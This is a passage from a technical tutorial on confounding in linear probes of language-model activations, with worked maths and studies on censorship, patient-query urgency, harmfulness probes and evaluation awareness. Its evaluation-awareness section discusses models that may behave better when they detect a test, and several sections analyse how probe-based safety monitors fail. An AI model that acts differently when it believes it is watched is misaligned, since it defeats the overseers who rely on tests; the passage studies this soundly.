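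A baseline can also fail because of its training data. In *The Entanglement Wall* (2026), which tests probes as detectors of risk, TF-IDF classifiers scored 0.976 to 0.987 on a broad dataset but only 0.535 to 0.567 on matched pairs. Text can still distinguish the members of a pair, because when the training data included matched pairs, TF-IDF and a small sentence-embedding model reached 0.865 to 0.955 on four such datasets. On the matched dataset where TF-IDF had scored near chance, activations then gave no detectable improvement over text. A probe trained on matched pairs therefore needs a word baseline with the same training.

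### Shuffled labels and 48 political prompts

Shuffling the labels checks the testing procedure. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, used shuffled labels in a study of political censorship in language models, mostly from Chinese developers. The probes separated 24 prompts on sensitive subjects, such as Tiananmen and Tibet, from 24 control prompts on other subjects with 100% accuracy on all nine models at every layer tested.

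Those scores came from the same 48 prompts that the probes were trained on. Qwen3-8B represents each prompt with 4,096 numbers, far more than a linear probe needs to fit any set of 48 labels. Frank shuffled the labels 200 times, and the probes still scored 100% from the third layer onwards. Probes trained on 16 prompts to distinguish food from technology also scored 100%.

Cross-validation gave a different result. With six random folds, shuffled labels scored about 50%, while the true labels scored between 73% and 100% across eight models. Frank concludes that the models encode a general concept of political sensitivity. The shuffled labels don't support that conclusion, because shuffling removes the labels' link to topic as well as their link to sensitivity. A probe trained to distinguish food from technology would presumably also score well above its shuffled-label baseline.

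Frank therefore also held out one category at a time, together with its controls, and averaged the six accuracies. The categories were Tiananmen, Tibet, Xinjiang, Xi Jinping and the Communist Party, Hong Kong, and COVID.

At each model's best layer, which Frank chose after seeing the held-out scores, the average was between 93.8% and 100%. Averaging over the middle and later layers instead lowers GLM-4's average from 94.8% to 78.8% and Phi-4's from 99.0% to 83.3%, but changes the other six models' averages by less than six points.

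The folds are also tiny. Frank gives their sizes as 2 to 8 prompts, but the listed sizes add up to 24 rather than the total of 48, and an accuracy of 62.5% on Tibet is impossible with the four prompts listed for it. Folds twice as big would fit both the total and the reported accuracies. Even then, the difference between a perfect model and the lowest-scoring one would be three or four prompts.

The main weakness is that all six categories concern Chinese politics and the controls don't, so a probe that detects Chinese politics as a subject would pass without detecting sensitivity. A bigger dataset wouldn't fix this, but adding uncontroversial questions about the Chinese government, such as ones about its railway budget, would help to separate sensitivity from subject.

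### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe trained on randomly shuffled labels learns nothing that carries over to new items. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a control task whose random labels a probe can learn. Using part-of-speech tagging with ELMo, a 2018 language model, they randomly assigned one of 45 tags to each distinct word and kept that tag wherever the word occurred. For example, "table" might always be tagged as an adverb.

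The control has *structure*, because the word determines the label, and *randomness*, because the label has nothing to do with grammar. A probe can do well only by identifying each word and memorising its tag. The highest possible score is the share of test words that also occur in training, plus chance accuracy on the rest. *Selectivity* is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control:

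| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the large one can memorise nearly any assignment of tags to words, so its 97.3% is weaker evidence about ELMo. Selectivity also changes which layer looks better. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer.

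Later work disputed what the control measures. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objected that the best model for a control task is a pure memoriser, and that the task is unlike language because "love" can never be a noun in one of its sentences and a verb in another. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that its own method reached 74.5% on random tags, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but its other experiments suggested the opposite. It questioned the assumption that control accuracy comes only from the probe. Activations encode which word the model is reading, so they also contribute to the control score.

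### One random label for every topic

The same design can measure how well a probe can exploit topic. Suppose the helpline's staff pick five of their ten topics at random and label every message on those topics 1, whether urgent or not, and every message on the other five 0. They then train a probe with its usual settings on a random split. The probe can predict these labels only by recognising the topics.

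Let $q$ be the probe's accuracy on this control. In the dataset with topics that are 80% or 20% urgent, a probe that recognises the two groups of topics with accuracy $q$ can use topic alone to reach an urgency accuracy of about

$$0.8q + 0.2(1-q) = 0.2 + 0.6q$$

This assumes that mistakes about topic are unrelated to urgency. If $q$ is 98%, the probe can reach 79% accuracy from topic alone, close to the 80% maximum. If $q$ is 60%, it can reach only 56%. Some groupings of topics are easier to learn than others, so the staff should average over several random groupings. The real grouping may be easier to learn than most random ones, because confounded topics such as medicine and dentistry often resemble each other.

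The control measures how much topic information the probe could use, which may be more than it does use. In the version of the data where half the examples in every topic are urgent, a probe might score 95% on urgency and 98% on the control. Its selectivity would be −3 points, even though topic does not predict urgency in that data.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used this kind of control for position. Its probes predict whether transplanting a hidden state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will recover the correct answer. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well using position alone. One control gave all states at a position the same random label. A second shuffled the real labels among states at the same position, which preserved each position's success rate. The real probes had a higher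 AUROC than the second control in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 on LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B.

If the labels in the confounded helpline dataset were shuffled within each topic, they would still be 80% predictable from topic, so a control probe trained on them could score up to about 80%. If a probe trained on the real labels scored 88%, the other eight points would have to come from differences within topics, such as urgency or the word "bleeding".

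### Conditional probing

Subtracting a baseline's score from a probe's score can understate what the activations add. Suppose a model's activations contain clear evidence of urgency but only weak evidence of topic. If topic and urgency are confounded in the dataset, the probe may score lower than a baseline that uses only the topic label. The difference will then be negative, even though the activations contain information about urgency that the label lacks.

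Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, avoid this by giving the baseline's input to both predictors. Let $Y$ be the label, $B$ the baseline's input, $\phi(X)$ the activations and $V$ a family of probes, such as all linear ones. For any input $R$, define

$$H_V(Y\mid R) = \inf_{f\in V}\ \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[R](Y)\big]$$

where $f[R](Y)$ is the probability that probe $f$ gives to the correct label. $H_V$ is the lowest average loss that any probe in the family can reach, in bits, so it measures how much uncertainty about the label remains. The contribution of the activations is

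$$H_V(Y\mid B) - H_V(Y\mid B, \phi(X))$$

Researchers train one probe on the baseline's input joined to the activations and another on the baseline's input joined to zeros, then compare the two probes' losses on test items.

In the confounded helpline data, half the messages are urgent, so a predictor with no input has 1 bit of uncertainty. Knowing the topic leaves

$$-0.8\log_2 0.8 - 0.2\log_2 0.2 = 0.722 \text{ bits}$$

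Suppose that the topic alone leaves 0.722 bits of uncertainty, activations alone leave 0.6, and the two together leave 0.5. Subtracting the activations-only result from the topic-only result puts the activations' contribution at 0.722 − 0.6 = 0.122 bits. Conditioning on the topic puts it at 0.722 − 0.5 = 0.222 bits. The first figure is 0.1 bits lower because it deducts the information that the topic label adds to the activations.

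For ELMo, the choice of method changes how the layers compare. Subtracting the input layer's result leaves 0.20 bits of information about part of speech in the next layer and 0.16 in the one after it. Conditioning on the input layer gives 0.22 and 0.20, so about half of the apparent loss between the two layers was information already available from the word itself. Small differences can reflect estimation error, though. For sentiment, conditioning gave the first of these layers 0.17 bits and subtraction gave it 0.18. With perfect estimates, conditioning could not give the lower figure, because an extra input can't hurt the best possible probe.

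Conditioning on $B$ removes only the information that $B$ contains. If half the texts in every topic are urgent, knowing the topic leaves the full 1 bit of uncertainty about urgency, so conditioning on the topic label doesn't lower the score of a probe that has memorised ten words such as "bleeding" and "burst". Conditioning on word counts removes what those words contribute. The result also depends on the family of probes. A linear probe can use a topic label to shift its threshold for each topic, but it can't give "burst" one weight in plumbing and another in photography.

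A probe also can't learn a weight for a topic label that is missing from training, such as public transport. For a topic-held-out split, $B$ must therefore be an embedding that can be computed for any text, such as an average of static word vectors. Such an embedding contains more than topic. It may also encode words like "immediately", and conditioning on it would then remove some of the evidence for urgency.

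*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2026) builds a baseline for cybersecurity questions from five sources, including the prompt, the answer and the model's token probabilities. It trains a classifier on each source, combines the five scores, and measures how much adding a sixth score, from the hidden states, raises AUROC. On multiple-choice questions, the gain was 0.029 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.060 for Llama-3.1-8B. Llama's gain shrank to 0.039 when the baseline also had the full text of the response.

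On another task, the models had to recall the catalogue identifiers of attack techniques and software weaknesses, and a response counted as wrong if it contained an identifier that doesn't exist. The hidden states added only 0.002 and 0.004 to the AUROC, but the identifiers alone already gave 0.983 on Qwen, so there was almost no room for improvement.

### Floor, ceiling and headroom

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes measuring a probe's score against that room. The *floor* is the best score possible from a restricted input that the researcher chooses in advance, such as the topic or the words. The *ceiling* is the best score possible from the full input, and the *headroom* is the distance between them. The normalised score is

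$$U = \frac{\text{probe score} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

Suppose the best possible predictor of urgency would be 95% accurate, because some messages are ambiguous. If a baseline that uses only topic is 80% accurate, a probe with 86% accuracy closes 40% of the gap between the baseline and the best possible predictor. If the baseline is 50% accurate, the same probe closes 80% of the gap.

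The ceiling can help explain why a probe scores lower on new data. In one of Garg's experiments, small networks estimated an effect from several simulated studies, and a probe predicted the studies' combined precision. When the simulated data became noisier, the probe's $R^2$ (the share of variance it explained) fell from 0.64 to 0.40. The ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the probe recovered 78% of the headroom before the change and 82% after it. The new data contained less information, and the network's representation had not become worse. A probe's lower score on an unfamiliar topic could have the same cause.

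Because its numerator is a subtraction, $U$ is still lower when the activations lack information that the floor's input contains. Garg also gives a conditional version, which uses the score from both inputs together. If the full text of the helpline's messages could remove 0.8 of the 1 bit of uncertainty, the probe in the earlier example would recover 23% of the headroom by subtraction and 43% by conditioning.

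For real text, nobody knows the exact floor or ceiling. A weak word classifier makes the floor too low, which makes $U$ too high. Garg sets the ceiling to 1 for most published language-model probes, so any error from this choice makes $U$ too low.

These baselines change the interpretation of some well-known results. Chen and colleagues trained probes to read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from Llama-2-Chat, with accuracies of 0.94 to 0.98. A classifier using only short word sequences from the conversations reached 0.92 to 0.98. The conversations were role-played to reveal these attributes, so, as Garg points out, the scores neither establish nor rule out that the model represents them. Gurnee and Tegmark's probes for the coordinates of places around the world did beat their baseline. Fragments of the place names gave an $R^2$ of 0.61, and the probes recovered 63%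 to 77% of the headroom above that. Within New York City, however, the probes scored 0.22 and 0.36, no better than the baseline of 0.33 given its margin of error.

A probe can score below the baseline even when the network encodes the information. For example, one network was trained on the board game Othello, in which captured discs change colour. A linear probe for whether each square was black, white or empty had an accuracy of 0.74, lower than the 0.80 from a predictor given who had placed each disc but not which discs had been captured. When the labels were instead "mine", "theirs" and "empty", relative to the player to move, a linear probe reached 0.99.

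## Datasets in which topic and property vary independently

A topic baseline measures how much of a probe's score topic could explain, but the probe still learns from confounded data. Researchers can instead choose or write texts so that topic and the target property vary independently. They use four main designs, shown here with the helpline's messages.

| Design | Example | What it cancels | What it leaves |
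|---|---|---|---|
| Equal label shares | Half the messages on every topic are urgent | Any gain from knowing the topic label | Finer differences of subject, and words peculiar to a topic |
| Matched pairs | One patient has run out of insulin, another will need more next month | Whatever the two texts share, including the details of the subject | Words peculiar to a topic, and anything else that always differs within a pair |
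| Crossed dataset | Urgent and routine messages, each in a formal and a chatty version | The confounder that the researcher crossed with the label | Confounders that nobody thought of |
| Wrong-way test set | Medical messages are mostly urgent in training but mostly routine in the test | Nothing, but it exposes reliance on the confounder | The fault in the training data |

Balancing the labels within each topic is easy when the dataset is large. Where each topic is 80% or 20% urgent, the helpline's staff could keep 20 urgent and 20 routine messages per topic, which leaves 400 of the 1,000. They could also keep every message and give those with the rarer label in each topic four times the weight. Neither method removes differences in subject within a topic, such as between chest pain and prescriptions, but matched pairs do.

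If every topic has the same share of urgent messages, topic is already crossed with the label. The term "crossed dataset" is more useful when the confounder is something else, such as format or length. Each additional factor with two values doubles the number of combinations, so crossing urgency with format, length and tone requires 16 kinds of message.

A wrong-way test set, which reverses the correlation between topic and property, needs no new training data. If the earlier toy probe, with direction $(2.4,\ 1)$, is tested on data in which 20% of medical messages and 80% of plumbing messages are urgent, it still labels every medical message urgent and every plumbing message non-urgent, so its accuracy falls from 80% to 20%. Its AUROC, which at 0.96 had made the problem easy to miss, falls to 0.36. A probe that used only the urgency direction would score 100% on both the original and the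 reversed data. The 20% doesn't estimate accuracy on ordinary messages, because the researcher chose the test set to make the topic misleading.

### Why pairs remove the topic term

The class-mean direction derived earlier contained an error term, because each topic's contribution $m_t$ had a different weight in the two classes. Now suppose pair $i$ is about topic $t_i$, and let $u_i$ be the more specific content that its two members share, such as the insulin. Their activations are

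$$x_i^+ = a + m_{t_i} + u_i + d, \qquad x_i^- = a + m_{t_i} + u_i$$

Subtracting one from the other leaves $d$, the effect of urgency. The average difference over all pairs is therefore also $d$, even if 80 pairs are about medicine and only 20 about plumbing, because each pair adds one text on its topic to each class.

Two complications remain. Urgency may add $c + e_t$ instead of $d$, where $e_t$ is peculiar to the topic, and the urgent member of each pair may consistently differ from the routine one in some other way, $r$. The average difference is then

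$$c + \sum_t P(t)\,e_t + r$$

where $P(t)$ is the share of pairs on topic $t$. The middle term, which includes the effect of words such as "bleeding", is why researchers must still hold out whole topics.

Holding out topics doesn't reveal $r$ if it is something like length, which can carry over to new topics.

Pairing also helps with logistic regression, which doesn't subtract the members of a pair. Each topic has equal numbers of urgent and non-urgent messages, so topic alone doesn't help the probe predict urgency.

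### Grading patients' queries

*CG-Probes* combines matched pairs with held-out topics. Its data came from 79,658 searches on the website of a Czech cancer centre. Oncologists helped to define three scales, each running from 0 to 2. Medical urgency runs from no action needed to calling an ambulance, psychological urgency from no distress to suicidal intent, and topic sensitivity from administrative matters to subjects such as prognosis and fertility. The team built the urgency probes in five steps:

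1. A topic model grouped the queries into clusters, and the team chose 861 clusters for training and 134 for the benchmark.
2. The logs contained only 28 queries at the highest grade of medical urgency and two at the highest grade of psychological urgency. The team kept these for testing and had Gemini 3.5 Flash rewrite ordinary queries as urgent ones on the same topic.
3. GPT-5.4-mini graded each rewritten query without knowing the intended grade. The team kept those on which the two agreed, 94% for medical and 90% for psychological urgency.
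4. An embedding model turned each query into a vector, and the average difference between grade 2 and grade 0 queries became the probe's direction.
5. Every cluster went wholly into the training, development or test set.

The team had a partner for 79% of the urgent queries graded 2 for medical urgency and 54% of those graded 2 for psychological urgency. For most of the others, it subtracted the average of the routine queries in the same cluster, which still removes $m_t$ but not the finer content $u_i$.

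Two oncologists graded the benchmark. The scores below are quadratic weighted kappas on 90 real queries (89 for sensitivity), with the agreement between the oncologists as a reference:

| Scale | Probe | gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | GPT-5.4 | Between oncologists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical urgency | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Psychological urgency | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Topic sensitivity | 0.58 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.82 |

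On the urgency scales, the probes did about as well as gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, a language model made for checking content, and took far less compute. But the team chose the best of 13 combinations of embedding model and instruction using these same real queries, so the probes' scores are somewhat too high. Scores depended heavily on the combination. For example, one embedding model scored 0.62 on psychological urgency with no instruction and 0.09 with a generic one. The 0.81 is also weak evidence of how well the probes detect suicidal intent, because the logs contained only two such queries.

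A separate check changed a query's urgency while keeping its topic, and compared the effect on the probe's score with that of a paraphrase. Changing the urgency moved the score 3.7 times as much as paraphrasing did for medical urgency and 6.2 times as much for psychological urgency, and in the expected direction in 94% to 99% of cases. This is better evidence than the kappas that the probes respond to urgency, since the topic stays the same within each comparison.

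The cluster split is weaker evidence of transfer to new topics than it appears. The topic model found 1,889 clusters in the searches of one cancer centre, so many held-out clusters probably have close neighbours in the training set.

### Evaluation or just the format of an evaluation?

Developers test language models before release, but the results are misleading if a model behaves better when it detects a test. Researchers call the ability to tell a test from ordinary use *evaluation awareness*, and have looked for it by training probes to separate benchmark questions from real users' messages. But benchmark questions tend to have a rigid layout, such as four lettered options, so the format predicts the label.

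In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, a study using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Devbunova (2026) varied the format of prompts (benchmark-style or casual) independently of their context (evaluation or deployment). The evaluation prompts were questions from three benchmarks (MMLU, ARC and GSM8K) and, for the casual format, opening lines from MuTual, a test of reasoning about dialogues. The deployment prompts were opening messages from ShareGPT, a collection of users' conversations with ChatGPT. Devbunova used DeepSeek-V3 to rewrite some of these messages as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems, which supplied the deployment prompts in benchmark style.

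The benchmark questions had a median length of 248 characters, compared with 113 for the ShareGPT messages. Devbunova therefore selected ShareGPT messages with the same distribution of lengths as the benchmark questions, which left 1,076 of each. One set of probes learned from only these two cells, as in earlier studies, and another from all four. All were logistic regressions on the last token's activation. At layer 24, they classified the following shares of prompts as evaluation:

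| Context | Format | Source | Trained on two cells | Trained on four cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Benchmark | MMLU, ARC, GSM8K | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Evaluation | Casual | MuTual | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Deployment | Casual | ShareGPT | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Deployment | Benchmark | ShareGPT, rewritten | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The probe trained on two cells misclassified almost every example from the two combinations it had not seen. It followed the layout rather than the formality of the language. When DeepSeek rewrote ShareGPT messages in an academic tone without a benchmark layout, the probe classified almost none of them as evaluation. Results at the other layers were similar.

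A small calculation shows that a probe can fail this way even when the model represents context. Let evaluation add $d$ to the activation and benchmark format add $h$, with the two perpendicular. Training on benchmark evaluations and casual deployments gives the class-mean direction $d + h$. If $d$ has length 1 and $h$ has length 2, the four kinds of prompt score as follows, relative to casual deployment:

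| Kind of prompt | Direction $d + h$ | Direction $d$ |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark evaluation | 5 | 1 |
| Benchmark deployment | 4 | 0 |
| Casual evaluation | 1 | 1 |
| Casual deployment | 0 | 0 |

With the threshold at 2.5, halfway between the training classes, the first probe classifies every benchmark prompt as evaluation and every casual prompt as deployment. Training on four cells of equal size cancels $h$ and leaves $d$, which classifies all four cells correctly.

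The drop from 94.5% to 7.2% fits this account, but another explanation is possible. Devbunova tested the second probe on a random 20% of the same four cells, where only the deployment prompts come from ShareGPT. A probe could therefore learn to tell MuTual from ShareGPT, and original exam questions from DeepSeek's rewritten ones, without detecting whether a prompt is a test. Length could also help, since the matching covered only two of the cells. The MuTual lines are shorter than the ShareGPT messages, and the benchmark questions are slightly shorter than the rewritten messages, so the evaluation prompts tend to be shorter in both formats.

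Devbunova tested both probes on new sources to see whether they could serve as general safety monitors. Neither classified any of 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench as evaluation. Like the MuTual lines, these prompts come from evaluation datasets, so the result suggests that the second probe had learned to recognise its training sources. The result isn't decisive, because harmful requests in plain language also resemble real user messages. A more direct test would hold out a benchmark, a second set of casual evaluation prompts and a second collection of user messages.

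*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar et al., 2026) reused the crossed dataset but asked the models themselves to judge the context. The best AUROC in 32 runs was 0.622. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model in Devbunova's study, scored 0.491, down from 0.644 on ordinary transcripts. Both Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B recognised over 90% of the benchmark evaluations but almost none of the deployment prompts in benchmark format.

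So a probe separated the contexts almost perfectly in a model whose own answers were no better than guessing. The model may contain information that it doesn't use in its answers, which is how Nayan and colleagues interpret a similar gap on another dataset. When they reworded the test prompts in that dataset, a probe kept an AUROC of at least 0.98, while Gemma's accuracy fell from 57.5% to 33.8%. But rewording a prompt doesn't change its content or give deployment prompts the layout of a test, so the probe could still have relied on the content. On the crossed dataset, the labels may also explain part of the gap, because the opening line of a dialogue contains little evidence that it comes from a test, while a trained probe can learn the style of the collection.

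The importance of format may also depend on the model's size. Singh and Chaudhary (2026) had six fairly small models classify prompts and explain their answers in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*. Formatting and artificial-looking details made up over 90% of the reasons given by models with fewer than 5 billion parameters, but about 60% for the largest, which more often recognised a benchmark or reasoned about the prompt's purpose. A model's explanation may not match what determined its answer, but the trend is a reason to repeat Devbunova's experiment on bigger models.

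### Sixteen matched pairs

In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) controlled the training data more tightly but tested the probe on a confounded contrast. They used 16 pairs of prompts that set the same task, with one prompt telling the model it was talking to a real user and the other telling it that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They took the average difference in the last token's activation between the paired prompts as the probe's direction.

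They tested this direction on 100 user messages from WildChat, another collection of ChatGPT conversations, and 100 prompts from MASK, a benchmark for honesty. The AUROC at the best layer was above 0.7 in all six models, which had between 7 and 49 billion parameters. None of the training pairs came from either source, so the probe can't have learned to recognise WildChat or MASK as collections.

Heidari and colleagues acknowledge that the test sets differ in topic, style and length, but argue that the direction is unlikely to reflect these differences much because the training pairs hold them constant. However, even a direction that does not encode topic can give some subjects higher scores than others, as in the earlier example of the parking messages. MASK prompts often assign the model a role, such as a supermarket manager whose boss wants them to give a false reason for a closure. The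 training pairs also describe the model's situation, so the direction may respond to such descriptions in general.

Their control used random directions, which had an average AUROC of about 0.5. The average has to be close to that, since reversing a direction turns an AUROC of 0.7 into 0.3 and a random draw is equally likely to give either. A useful control would compare the probe with the most extreme random directions, choosing the best layer for each. Choosing the layer by its test score also favours the probe, whose AUROC was below 0.5 at several layers, especially in the Olmo models.

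The problem is clearest in Nemotron-49B. When Heidari and colleagues averaged the probe's score over all tokens, its AUROC on MASK was about 0.3 from the middle layers onwards. The threshold and orientation that worked for GSM8K and TruthfulQA gave below-chance accuracy on MASK. A direction for evaluation should put all three benchmarks on the same side of the user messages. In this model, at least, the score seems to depend on which benchmark the prompts came from.

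Combining the two studies' data could address weaknesses in each. A probe trained on the 16 pairs and tested on Devbunova's four cells could not have learned to recognize the sources during training, and to do well it would have to correctly classify deployment prompts in benchmark format.

### Dangerous subjects and harmful requests

A request to write malware and a request to explain how an antivirus program detects it share a topic, but only the first is harmful. Many harmfulness probes are trained on data in which topic and harmfulness always go together. The harmful examples concern weapons, hacking or fraud, and the harmless ones concern recipes or homework.

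*False Sense of Security* tested how much such probes rely on words and phrasing. The team trained probes on the last token's activation to separate harmful requests from ordinary instructions. Classifiers that only counted words and short phrases were 84% to 100% accurate on this kind of data, and usually above 95%. The team then used GPT-4o to replace the harmful content of the requests with something harmless while keeping their grammar and length.

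The probes' accuracy fell from at least 98.6% on the original requests to between 8% and 37% on the harmless versions, most of which they flagged as harmful. When GPT-4o also changed the phrasing of the harmless versions, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. The probes had therefore learned how the harmful requests in their training data were typically phrased.

Some of the recovery may instead come from the style of GPT-4o's paraphrases, which could resemble the harmless training data. The team also found evidence that the probes rely on individual words. On XSTest, which includes harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to "kill" a Python process, the probes flagged 40% to 80% of the harmless questions.

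These results are strong evidence against probes trained this way, but weaker evidence about what the models represent. The team points out that the models themselves, when asked, correctly classified at least 96.5% of the harmful requests and 99.8% of the ordinary instructions. That test used the original datasets, on which counting words also works well, so it doesn't show that the models would classify the altered requests correctly.

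*The Entanglement Wall* used 450 matched pairs of requests that keep a dangerous subject while changing what the user wants, which neither the altered requests nor the XSTest questions do. Language models drafted a harmful and a legitimate request on each subject, in similar form, and the author reviewed every pair by hand. Class-mean probes for five models, trained on ordinary harmful and harmless data, had AUROCs of 0.996 to 0.999 on broad test data, but 0.701 to 0.860 on the main set of 70 pairs.

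Within a pair, the harmful request scored higher than its partner 83% to 93% of the time. Both requests in a pair share a subject, so the probes do detect something about the request besides its subject. But the subject also shifts the score by an amount that varies from one subject to another, so a single threshold for all subjects is nearly useless. With their original thresholds, the probes caught at least 94% of the harmful requests but also blocked 69% to 99% of the legitimate ones (69 of 70 for the worst probe). Even with thresholds chosen on other matched pairs, the average of the two error rates (harmful requests missed and legitimate requests blocked) was 23% to 33%.

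*False Sense of Security* describes reliance on superficial patterns as inherent to probing. *The Entanglement Wall* gives a reason to doubt this, because training on matched pairs restored the distinction in all three models it tested. However, the study's word baselines also recovered part of the distinction from the text alone.

The same probes blocked few of the harmless questions in XSTest, so passing a test of harmless questions with alarming words does not guarantee that a probe will correctly handle legitimate requests on dangerous subjects. The probes in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* did worse on this kind of test, flagging 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

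A dataset that fully crosses topic with harmfulness also needs harmful requests about ordinary subjects, such as a request for a message that will cut someone off from their friends. A probe that detects dangerous subjects instead of harmfulness would miss these requests. If all the pairs are about dangerous subjects, they can reveal only the probe's false positives.

### What a rewriting model adds

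Writing matched texts by hand is slow, so researchers often generate them with a language model. Anything the model consistently adds to one class becomes part of $r$, the difference that pairing can't cancel.

Devbunova's audit found that when DeepSeek turned users' messages into multiple-choice questions, it sometimes added the answer or part of a solution. The probe trained on two cells classified 55–70% of the rewritten messages as evaluation before Devbunova removed these additions, and 94–95% afterwards. For versions that were also in a formal tone, the share rose from 51–68% to 88–91%.

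The added answers made the rewritten messages look less like benchmark questions, which don't come with answers. They may have had such a large effect because the probe reads only the last token, which changes when an answer is added to the end of a prompt. Without the audit, the probe would have seemed much less dependent on format than it was. Artefacts of rewriting can therefore hide confounders as well as create them.

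A more common risk is that the model rewrites only one class. In *CG-Probes*, patients wrote the routine queries, while Gemini wrote most of the urgent ones used for training. The pairs therefore differ in author as well as urgency, and the probe could learn to recognise Gemini's style. The team asked Gemini to keep each query's length and tone, and used a different model to write the synthetic test queries. Its best safeguard was testing on real queries, because patients wrote all of them and recognising machine-written text would do little to help the probe grade them.

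Machine-written test items can also be too easy. The language models that *CG-Probes* used for comparison had kappas of 0.94 to 0.99 on synthetic queries but 0.64 to 0.89 on real ones. GPT-5.4, which wrote the synthetic test queries, probably made the urgency more explicit than patients do. The medical urgency probe scored about the same on both sets, with 0.63 on synthetic queries and 0.65 on real ones.

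If the model rewrites both members of each pair in the same way, its general style doesn't distinguish them. Researchers can also measure the style's effect by having the model paraphrase routine messages without making them urgent. Any rise in the probe's scores then comes from the rewriting.

### When the property comes with the subject

Some properties can't vary while the subject stays the same. The topic sensitivity scale in *CG-Probes* grades the subject, whatever the tone of the query, so a question about losing a leg is sensitive even when the patient sounds calm. *CG-Probes* therefore had no same-topic pairs for this scale. In its counterfactual test, changing the grade moved the sensitivity score only 1.9 times as much as paraphrasing did, and in the expected direction in 78% of cases.

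How far topic and property can vary independently depends on how broadly the researcher defines a topic. "What does HER2-positive mean?" and "How do I tell my children about the diagnosis?" could both concern breast cancer, but only the second gets the top grade for sensitivity. Matching questions by disease would remove the differences between cancers but keep the difference between explaining a test result and talking to one's children, which is part of what the sensitivity scale measures.

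Using many subjects is another option. Suppose subject $t$ contributes $m_t = s_t\,g + n_t$, where $s_t$ is 1 for a sensitive subject and 0 for any other, $g$ is common to all sensitive subjects, and $n_t$ is everything else about the subject. With $K$ subjects of each kind in equal amounts, the class-mean direction is

$$g + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{\text{sensitive}} n_t - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{\text{other}} n_t$$

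If the $n_t$ point in unrelated directions and are three times as long as $g$, the unwanted part is typically $3\sqrt{2/K}$ times as long as $g$. This ratio is 2.1 with four subjects of each kind and 0.4 with 100. Collecting more queries on the same subjects doesn't reduce it.

The $n_t$ average out only if the sensitive subjects have nothing else in common. In *CG-Probes*, the lowest grade consists of administrative queries by definition, so comparing it with the highest grade mostly separates clinical from administrative text. Comparing the top two grades, which are both clinical, would avoid this. The oncologists also found the boundary between those two grades the hardest to draw, and 100 of their 101 disagreements about sensitivity concerned whether a physical emergency makes a subject highly sensitive. The team settled these with a rule. Political sensitivity, which Frank probed with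 prompts about China, is similarly hard to separate from subject, because the subject largely determines whether a prompt is sensitive.

Other properties depend on facts outside the text. *The Entanglement Wall* treats harmfulness as a joint result of the wording, the user's intention and circumstances such as authorisation. A security tester with a company's permission and an intruder without it could send the same request. Similarly, a benchmark question could come from an evaluator or from a student who wants help with homework. A perfectly matched pair would then be two identical texts with opposite labels. These produce identical activations, so no probe can do better than chance on them. The researcher has to state the difference in the prompt, as Heidari and colleagues did with "AI evaluator", and the probe may then learn to detect the statement rather than the property.

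## Removing topic from the activations

Researchers can't always rebuild a confounded dataset, because they may have only the stored activations or lack the money to have new texts written and labelled. They can instead try to remove topic from the activations, or train the probe to rely less on it.

### Subtracting each topic's mean

The simplest method is to average the activations of all the texts on a topic and subtract that average from each of them. In the class-mean model used earlier, a message on topic $t$ with label $y$ has the mean activation $a + m_t + y\,d$. If a share $p_t$ of the topic's messages are urgent, the topic's average is

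$$a + m_t + p_t\,d$$

and subtracting it leaves $(y - p_t)\,d$.

The topic's own contribution, $m_t$, is gone, and urgent and non-urgent messages on the same topic still differ by $d$. But the average also contained $p_t\,d$, so the subtraction removes real differences in urgency between topics. With medicine 80% urgent and plumbing 20% urgent, the amount of $d$ in each kind of message changes as follows:

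| Message | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, urgent | 1 | 0.2 |
| Medicine, not urgent | 0 | −0.8 |
| Plumbing, urgent | 1 | 0.8 |
| Plumbing, not urgent | 0 | −0.2 |

After the subtraction, an urgent medical message is closer to a non-urgent plumbing message than to an urgent plumbing message. Suppose a probe uses exactly the right direction, and its scores have random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. Its AUROC over all messages falls from 0.92 to 0.79, although its AUROC within each topic is still 0.92. In a topic where every message is urgent, the subtraction removes the urgency signal completely.

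Researchers can do better by subtracting the midpoint between the average activations of a topic's urgent and non-urgent messages, which is $a + m_t + d/2$ regardless of $p_t$. Computing this midpoint requires labels, so they can use it only for training topics. If they computed it for a held-out topic, they would be using the test labels to set the probe's threshold for that topic.

Neither version helps when topic leakage comes from words specific to each topic. After centring, the word "bleeding" still separates urgent medical messages from other medical messages, so a probe can still learn to rely on it.

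### Keeping test messages out of the averages

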